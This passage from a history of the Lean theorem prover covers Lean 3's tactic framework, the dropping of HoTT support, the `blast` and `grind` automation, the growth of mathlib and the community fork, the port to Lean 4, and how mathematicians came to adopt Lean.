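Lean 3 removed backtracking from tactics as well. In Lean 2, a tactic returned a list of possible next states, and if the proof failed from one state, Lean could try the next. In Lean 3, a tactic returns one state or fails. To prove "p or q" from q, a user might call `constructor`, which chooses a side of the "or", and then `assumption`. This fails in Lean 3 because `constructor` chooses the left side, p, and Lean doesn't go back to try q, as Isabelle would. But since tactics were now ordinary programs, Ebner and colleagues could define a backtracking version in a few lines of Lean.

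They also compared Lean's speed with that of other systems. In the first three rows of this table, a tactic constructs a procedure that decides whether two elements of a type are equal. The last row is a proof script of 1,062 tactics that another program generated.

| Task | Other system | Lean 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality of truth values | Idris, 0.3 s | 0.002 s |
| Equality of lists | Idris, 10.7 s | 0.007 s |
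| Equality of lists with a fixed length | Idris, 18.4 s | 0.012 s |
| Script of 1,062 tactics | Coq, 2.09 s | 3.25 s, or 1.55 s after tuning |

Tactics in Idris, a programming language with dependent types, are also written in the language itself. But Idris copies an entire expression each time one passes between a tactic and the rest of the system, which Lean avoids. In another test, a solver for equations such as (b·a)·c = a·(c·b) ran twice as fast in Lean as in Rtac, a tactic language for Coq, on the small problems and more than six times as fast on the largest.

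Lean's own developers chose these tests, and the Coq script, which is closest to an ordinary proof, shows the smallest difference. The tools users built are better evidence for the design. By August 2018, de Moura could list a solver for ring equations that Carneiro wrote in about 500 lines, a 200-line tactic by Johannes Hölzl for transferring theorems between types, and a procedure for linear inequalities from the company Galois. The largest example, a complete automated prover for first-order logic, took 2,200 lines. He also listed things users still could not do, including writing their own elaboration strategies.

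### The end of HoTT support

Lean 3 could not run Lean 2's second library, which was for homotopy type theory. The library had more than 25,000 lines by the end of 2015 and covered most of the first seven chapters of the subject's standard textbook. *Homotopy Type Theory in Lean* (van Doorn, von Raumer and Buchholtz, 2017) describes its focus as synthetic homotopy theory, which studies the shapes of spaces directly in type theory.

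De Moura says this was because he was "basically implementing two systems" and was the only person working on Lean full-time. He and Georges Gonthier had proposed to Microsoft Research a larger project on Lean and AI in education, but did not get funding.

Automation made it harder to support both modes. A solver should be able to derive f(a) = f(b) from a = b. But if f(n) is a list of length n, the two sides have different types, the same problem that pairs had caused in the prototype. In *The Lean Theorem Prover and Automation*, de Moura (2016) again uses heterogeneous equality and later converts the result back to ordinary equality. The conversion works if any two proofs of an equality are the same, which HoTT does not assume. De Moura could handle many special cases in HoTT mode, but he had no general solution.

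Floris van Doorn, one of the HoTT library's main authors, maintained Lean 2 for HoTT until 2018. Meanwhile, Ebner found what de Moura calls a "hack" to simulate HoTT in Lean 3. The obstacle was that an equality in `Prop` has at most one proof (Carneiro 2025). Users can define a second equality in `Type`, where proofs can differ. Van Doorn confirmed in *HoTT in Lean 3* (2017) that Lean never moves a type declared in `Type` into `Prop`.

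They also have to avoid *singleton elimination*, a rule that lets a proof of the built-in equality produce data. With it, they could turn a path into a built-in equality and then back into a path. Since all proofs of the built-in equality are the same, this would make all paths between two points equal and erase the differences that HoTT studies.

### Were the old libraries ported?

Hales complained in his 2018 review that "Lean 3 broke the Lean 2 libraries" and that nobody had yet ported them. When Massot asked which libraries Hales meant, Carneiro replied that Hales was wrong on this point. He admitted that nobody had ported the files directly, but said they had been "morally" ported. He attributed the decision to start afresh more to new management and different design choices than to incompatibility.

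They were talking about different things. Lean 2's standard library included the real and complex numbers, unique factorization and Sylow's theorem on finite groups. Carneiro meant that Lean 3's users had developed such mathematics again, and *Formal Methods in Mathematics and the Lean Theorem Prover* (Avigad, 2017) names rebuilding the library as a main focus in January 2017. But rebuilding it didn't help people who had their own Lean 2 files, and some of the mathematics, such as the HoTT library, had no place in Lean 3's main library.

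De Moura had never promised compatibility. When a newcomer, Julin S (2022), suggested that Lean made too many incompatible changes, the mathematician Johan Commelin replied that its first versions were best seen as research projects. Lean had about thirty users at the time of the break from Lean 2, so it affected few people.

### From blast to grind

Lean was originally meant to combine a proof assistant with strong automation. De Moura and Selsam tried to provide that automation with `blast`, a tactic that used methods from Z3. In his history, de Moura dates the start of `blast` to 2016, alongside Lean 3, but his slides from that January already include proofs by `blast` in Lean 2. One of these proofs shows that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, even when the list's type includes its length.

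`blast` relied on *congruence closure* and *E-matching*. Congruence closure groups terms that are known to be equal and merges groups as new equations arrive. E-matching is the pattern matching that Z3 uses for "for all" statements. De Moura compared the list of known facts to a blackboard that the tactic keeps adding to until the goal follows.

The 2017 paper on Lean 3 presents the two methods as parts that users can combine, and does not describe `blast`. It includes a short tactic, `eblast`, which repeats E-matching until it proves the goal or finds nothing new. Another tactic, `rsimp`, uses the two methods to simplify terms. Suppose f(x, x) = x for every x, a = g(b) and a = b. The ordinary simplifier cannot reduce f(g(a), a) to b, because it applies equations in one direction and may turn a into g(b) or g(a) into g(g(b)). `rsimp` first works out that a, b, g(a), g(b) and f(g(a), a) are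 all equal, then replaces each with the shortest term in the group, here b.

Even with these parts, Lean 3 had weaker automation than its older competitors. Hölzl, who had worked with Isabelle, said in 2018 that he stated intermediate steps less often in Lean, partly because Isabelle had more automation to prove them.

De Moura returned to the idea with `grind`, a tactic that he and Morrison released in August 2025. It again uses congruence closure and E-matching, and it adds case analysis and separate solvers for linear arithmetic and commutative rings. These all share one list of facts, which de Moura calls a "virtual whiteboard". `grind` supports dependent types and is part of Lean's standard distribution.

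`grind` is competitive but not the strongest tactic on every kind of problem. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) ranks it second of three in tests on integers and natural numbers, behind QuerySMT, which builds Lean proofs using hints from an external SMT solver. `grind` sets stricter conditions on the lemmas it receives than the other two tactics do, but it also benefits from attributes that give it extra guidance on how to use those lemmas.

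`grind` also has some of Z3's old unpredictability. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) found that changing `grind`'s hand-tuned heuristics could help with one proof and break another. They trained four models to predict which case split would work, and none did better than chance. They solved this by running the original `grind` first and intervening only if it failed. With one such intervention, `grind` proved five theorems on which it had run out of time.

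`grind` gained an interactive mode within months of its release, so users can now direct the search themselves, as de Moura had wanted since his work on Z3. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.30.0* (2026) describes a second interactive mode, `sym =>`, which, unlike the first, does not introduce hypotheses automatically.

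## mathlib and the Lean 3 community

The mathematicians who made Lean 3 popular found it through a few personal contacts, starting with a 2015 course on Lean 2 at Carnegie Mellon. Edmund Clarke had suggested the course, and de Moura, Avigad and Kong wrote the lecture notes as they taught it. The notes became the tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean*. Hales came to every lecture, and de Moura counts getting him excited about Lean as the project's "first win".

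Two years later, Hales spoke at Big Proof, a programme at the Newton Institute in Cambridge. He proposed a database of theorem statements, written precisely in a proof assistant. It would leave out most of the proofs, because nobody could hope to formalize 2,000 years of them. Someone in the audience asked which system he would use, and he said Lean. Several people then gathered around him to argue for other systems.

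Buzzard was watching remotely. He told Strogatz, in *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, that he had never heard of Lean, searched for it and found hardly any mathematics in it. It did not even have the complex numbers, which Lean 2's library had included. But Buzzard took Hales's choice of Lean seriously because Hales knew many proof assistants and cared about the mathematics done in university departments.

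### The split of 2017

At the end of Big Proof, de Moura and his colleagues decided to move much of Lean's library into a separate repository, mathlib. Hölzl (2018) explains in *mathlib* that de Moura wanted more flexibility. De Moura compares Lean to a cathedral, which a small team builds to a plan, and mathlib to a bazaar, where anyone can set up a stall.

mathlib also took in material from `library_dev`, a repository of Avigad's that dated from September 2016. In a chat thread, *How old is `mathlib`?* (Kudryashov, 2019), Avigad explained that most of both sources came from Lean 2 and that some parts went back to Lean 0.1. Carneiro rewrote a lot of it, but the basic algebraic structures, sets, lists and integers survived. Lean 3's users had therefore inherited more from Lean 2 than Carneiro suggested in 2018, when he said that nobody had ported its files directly.

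Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl, both at Carnegie Mellon, ran the new library. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2020) reports that it grew from 15,000 lines to 140,000 in a little over two years. By then 73 people had contributed, and 11 maintainers managed their work. In between, according to Hölzl's slides, the library had 54,000 lines in January 2018 and 92,000 later that year.

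Another 19,000 lines stayed in Lean's own repository, including the tactic framework but also the natural numbers, the integers and much of basic algebra. mathlib's contributors depended on this code every day and could not change it without de Moura.

### A library for mathematicians

mathlib uses classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Many users of other proof assistants prefer constructive logic. A constructive proof that every real number is either zero or not zero has to include a method for telling which, and no program can do this for every number given as an endless decimal. Buzzard had been a number theorist for 20 years without hearing of this problem. In *mathematicians' favorite proof assistant?* (Cha, 2023), he recalled a paper on a large Coq proof in group theory that took a long detour to avoid the complex numbers for this reason. Mathematicians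 who read such things, he said, "just think '?'". When Lean's users asked for a classical library, Carneiro and Hölzl told them to go ahead. Coq's users can assume the same axioms, so this was a difference in habits more than in logic.

The contributors also built one library in which all the parts had to fit together. Metric spaces show why this took planning. A metric gives the distance between any two points, and every metric determines a topology, which records which sets are open. The obvious design is to have Lean calculate the topology from the metric. But then there are two ways to get a topology on pairs of points from the spaces X and Y:

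- define a metric on the pairs and calculate its topology
- calculate the topologies of X and Y and combine them.

A mathematician regards the results as the same topology. In Lean they are two different definitions, and Lean may reject a theorem about one where the other is required. mathlib therefore stores a topology in every metric space, along with a proof that it agrees with the metric. For pairs, the stored topology is the combined one, so both routes give the same definition. If two people had written separate libraries and made this choice differently, their theorems would not have worked together.

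Lean 3's backtracking search for such structures follows rules, such as that every metric space is a topological space. By late 2019, importing all of mathlib gave the search 4,256 rules. A rule that led back to its starting point could trap the search in a loop, so contributors had to keep the rules free of cycles.

Anyone could contribute, though Carneiro says Avigad doubted at first that a completely open project would work. Newcomers could get help quickly in a live chat room, where in the summer of 2017 Carneiro, Hölzl and Hudon answered questions from Buzzard, Massot and Kim Morrison, another mathematician. Buzzard could find almost nothing to read that made sense without a background in computer science, so he relied on Carneiro. The chat moved to the program Zulip in February 2018. By 2020 it could get 200 to 300 messages a day, according to *Hanging out with the Lean crowd*, a post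 on the mailing list for the proof assistant Agda.

### De Moura and his users

De Moura was still the only person working on Lean full-time, and he had to justify the work to Microsoft. "I need success stories to tell upper management," he wrote to Avigad in 2017, adding that it would be great to have Hales using Lean. He was also struggling with problems reported by a team that wanted to verify a compiler. He had stopped answering Morrison, which he called sad but necessary, because Morrison's requests would otherwise have taken all his time.

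In his 2025 history, he writes openly about how angry he became. He recalls heated exchanges with Carneiro and many threats to fork Lean (start a separate version from its public source code). He quotes himself describing the users at the time as "a bunch of entitled brats". Microsoft had not planned for these users either. Buzzard says the company asked him why he was pushing the library when Lean 3 was only an experiment. He says he apologized but told them it was too much fun to stop.

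Users often complained about small things they could not fix themselves. In *cons overload* (Lau, 2018), Kenny Lau was annoyed that lists and multisets (lists without an order) used the same symbol, `::`. Buzzard replied that Carneiro would love to change this but de Moura was not interested. By that April, Carneiro had concluded that de Moura would probably never accept a change from mathlib, and was spending most of his time working around Lean's core library.

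The same month, de Moura released Lean 3.4. According to its release notes, he was developing Lean 4 in a private repository, and users should not expect it to be compatible with Lean 3. In *Lean 3.4*, a thread that Massot (2018) started, Hudon wondered why the repository was private, and de Moura answered, "I want to work in peace." He said he had tried open development and it did not work for him. He had "never felt harassed by Z3 users," he added, and said Z3 had been easier because it was already mature when Microsoft published the code and its users were software developers.

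The replies were friendly. Massot said he had no objection to private development, but pointed out that Lean's website had still been inviting contributions, which could only frustrate everyone. De Moura agreed to remove the word "collaborative". Sean Leather, who had used Lean since version 2, reread all his emails and comments in case he had been rude. He had seen no obvious harassment in public, but acknowledged that it might have happened elsewhere.

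The surviving threads support Leather's impression, but they do not include private messages. Even polite requests can wear down someone who works alone. About 15 minutes after de Moura's remark about harassment, Lau asked him whether Lean 4 would have coinduction, and Massot wrote, "Kenny, don't start harassing Leo!"

### Lean 4 and the community's Lean 3

De Moura also had technical reasons for starting again. Users liked writing tactics in Lean, so he decided to write most of Lean itself in Lean. This required making it a general-purpose programming language, and *Lean4* (Ullrich, 2018) lists a compiler to machine code among the additions. Editor tools were another reason. Lean 3 had no proper representation of the text a user had typed and used the kernel's expressions instead, so tools could not reliably write some code for the user, such as a definition by cases.

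Breaking compatibility seemed manageable at the time. De Moura told Gigante that mathlib had only 40,000 lines when he and Ullrich began, so in the worst case people could rewrite it. Hölzl's count for January 2018 is higher, at 54,000 lines, but a library of that size could also have been rewritten.

Meanwhile, Lean 3 needed a maintainer. Users had considered a fork in early 2018 but rejected it because they would have had to keep up with de Moura's changes. A year later, Lean 3 was hardly changing. In *Lean Community Fork*, Carneiro (2019) wrote that "the line between 'stable' and 'abandoned' is thin" and proposed that the community take over. Massot was not convinced. He wanted more mathematics in mathlib and thought that keeping de Moura happy mattered more than being able to change a few definitions. Carneiro answered that a fork would leave de Moura alone and still let users fix their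 problems.

De Moura had suggested this himself. In the 2018 thread he said he had told Carneiro that anyone was free to fork Lean and run it differently. Hudon published the first build of the community's version on 20 April 2019 and reported that Ullrich seemed relieved to be rid of the bugs. Users called it 3.5c, with a "c" for "community". Ebner went on to maintain the community's version, which de Moura said he did "heroically".

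The fork gave mathlib's contributors control of the core library. *tiny stdlib between core and mathlib* (Commelin, 2020) describes experiments with moving algebra out of core. But contributors knew that Lean 4 would replace Lean 3. In *docstrings for lean* (Ayers, 2018), Morrison had already advised against accepting any change that would take much effort to repeat in Lean 4.

Lean 4 could compile itself by October 2020. De Moura, who had stayed away from the community's first two meetings, presented it publicly at the one in January 2021. That April, Lean 4's developers proposed rules for the new forum. In *Community Guidelines*, Selsam (2021) asked people to say something nice about a new feature before pointing out its limitations.

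By then the library was far too large to rewrite by hand. It had about 750,000 lines when Buzzard spoke to Strogatz, and more than a million by the time of the move to Lean 4. Selsam started a program called MathPort to translate the library automatically, and Carneiro joined him as an intern. Carneiro (2021), in *Porting Mathlib*, names Microsoft Research as the funder. MathPort could not translate the tactics, so people had to rewrite them. In 2022 de Moura hired Carneiro and Morrison to do this. They were the two users he had found hardest to deal with, and he says he made peace with the community around that time.

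Volunteers helped to finish the port in 2023. Some people had feared that users would be divided between versions for years, as Python's were between 2 and 3, but this did not happen. Still, de Moura's decision led to much more work than he expected, because the library had grown to about twenty times its size when he made it. Private development gave him the quiet he wanted. The port was necessary because he broke compatibility, which he might have done even if he had worked in public.

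### Two challenges that kept Lean alive

De Moura's manager at Microsoft, Tom Ball, had protected the project. That protection ended when Ball gave up management in 2019, but de Moura says that Selsam saved Lean. Selsam proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and announced that he would use Lean for it. The director of Microsoft Research loved the idea, and Selsam joined the company. Later that year, Buzzard gave a talk at Microsoft Research that became one of the lab's most watched.

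OpenAI and Meta also tried to solve the challenge with Lean. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, reached silver-medal standard.

The second challenge came from Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist. In 2018 Buzzard and others had begun to define perfectoid spaces, which Scholze invented, in Lean. Science News reports that this took them months and many thousands of lines. By 2020 Scholze was worried about one of his own theorems. He and Dustin Clausen were developing a way to use algebraic methods in analysis, and much of it rested on the theorem's proof, which he suspected nobody else had checked. He asked Buzzard whether the mathematicians at Imperial who were studying his lecture notes had gone through the details. They had not, because they had allowed two hours to reach that chapter.

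Scholze's public challenge to formalize the theorem became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Commelin led the team. By May 2021, after about five months, they had checked the part that worried Scholze most and found only minor things to correct. Scholze called one of them "precisely the kind of oversight I was worried about". They completed the whole theorem in July 2022 and simplified the proof along the way. Commelin said he could see only two steps ahead at any time, and that Lean's display of what remained to be proved guided him.

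This was the success story de Moura had been asking for, and it came from the library and the version of Lean that the community maintained. Early in 2022, Microsoft gave him three positions, two of them for Ebner and Ullrich.

The support did not last. OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Microsoft's leaders that August, and de Moura says that within months everything was about AI. Microsoft cancelled Ullrich's position, and de Moura left for Amazon in March 2023. The two challenges had kept Lean going at Microsoft for about four years, long enough for de Moura and Ullrich to found the Lean FRO that summer.

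### Why mathematicians chose Lean

Carneiro, who knows several proof assistants well, does not think Lean won on technical merit alone. In Cha's thread, he said he preferred Lean's interface to Coq's, but that the technical differences "are not massive" and the cultural difference was much bigger. Buzzard thought it helped that Lean had "no history". Coq and its relatives already had followings among computer scientists and constructivists, whose interests had little to do with the work of mathematics departments. Morrison mentioned "social accidents", such as Carneiro's willingness to answer questions at any hour.

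These opinions come from people who stayed with Lean, writing on its own forum. But in *Hanging out with the Lean crowd*, an Agda user came to much the same view from outside, attributing Lean's appeal less to the system than to the large and welcoming group that developed mathlib.

De Moura gives three other reasons: the developers listened to users, made Lean fast enough for large projects, and let users extend it. The first fits the early years better than it fits the events of 2018. He told Peterman, in *Creator of Lean*, that Avigad could ask for a feature and get it the same day, and that Avigad had persuaded him to choose dependent types. Between 2018 and 2021, however, Carneiro and the other maintainers did most of the listening. De Moura also told Peterman that he wished he had worked on his people skills before starting Lean.

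The evidence for extensibility is stronger. De Moura says he made Lean easy to extend because he was working alone and could not do everything himself. mathlib now contains about 50,000 lines of such extensions, including tools that check contributions for consistency. Without these extensions, the maintainers would have needed help far more often from de Moura, who had stopped providing it.

One mathematician moved from Isabelle to Lean to formalize a space whose points are themselves metric spaces, because the formalization relies heavily on dependent types. Coq has dependent types too, so they cannot explain why mathematicians preferred Lean to Coq. The welcome and the classical library are better explanations. Lean's lead was limited to mathematicians. Commelin pointed out in 2023 that Coq and Isabelle still had more users overall, mostly computer scientists.

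### The publicity for Hartnett's book

Early publicity for Hartnett's *The Proof in the Code* annoyed some researchers more than a year before the book came out. It said that mathematicians had recognized Lean's potential to become a "truth oracle" that could verify or refute any assertion. In *Quanta's abstract of THE PROOF IN CODE*, Schwahn (2025) quoted Josselin Poiret's complaint that the text was "erasing decades of proof assistant research". Jon Sterling, another critic, wanted the Lean team to say publicly whether they agreed with it.

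The history supports Poiret. In *What Is the Point of Computers?*, Buzzard (2021) traces proof assistants back to the 1960s. In 2004, nine years before Lean, Avigad and three colleagues formalized the prime number theorem in Isabelle, and Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq. mathlib itself took a good deal from these systems. Chris Wong noted in Schwahn's thread that mathlib's treatment of limits was close to a direct copy of Isabelle's.

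Lean's users disagreed about how much this mattered. Morrison and others thought nobody should expect a popular book's blurb to read like a research paper. Carneiro objected to the "truth oracle" because logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide every mathematical statement. Jireh Loreaux drafted a version saying such tools had existed for decades. A member of *Quanta* magazine's advisory board offered to pass on comments, and Sterling suggested a joint paper on the history of proof assistants.

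When the book came out in June 2026, the description had changed from "oracle" to "truth machine". The Simons Foundation's *Quanta Books Releases The Proof in the Code* describes this as a guarantee that a given proof is correct, which is much closer to what a proof assistant does. It still mentions no earlier system. In it, Hartnett attributes Lean's success to the "sheer enthusiasm and doggedness" of a small group, which is close to Carneiro's explanation.
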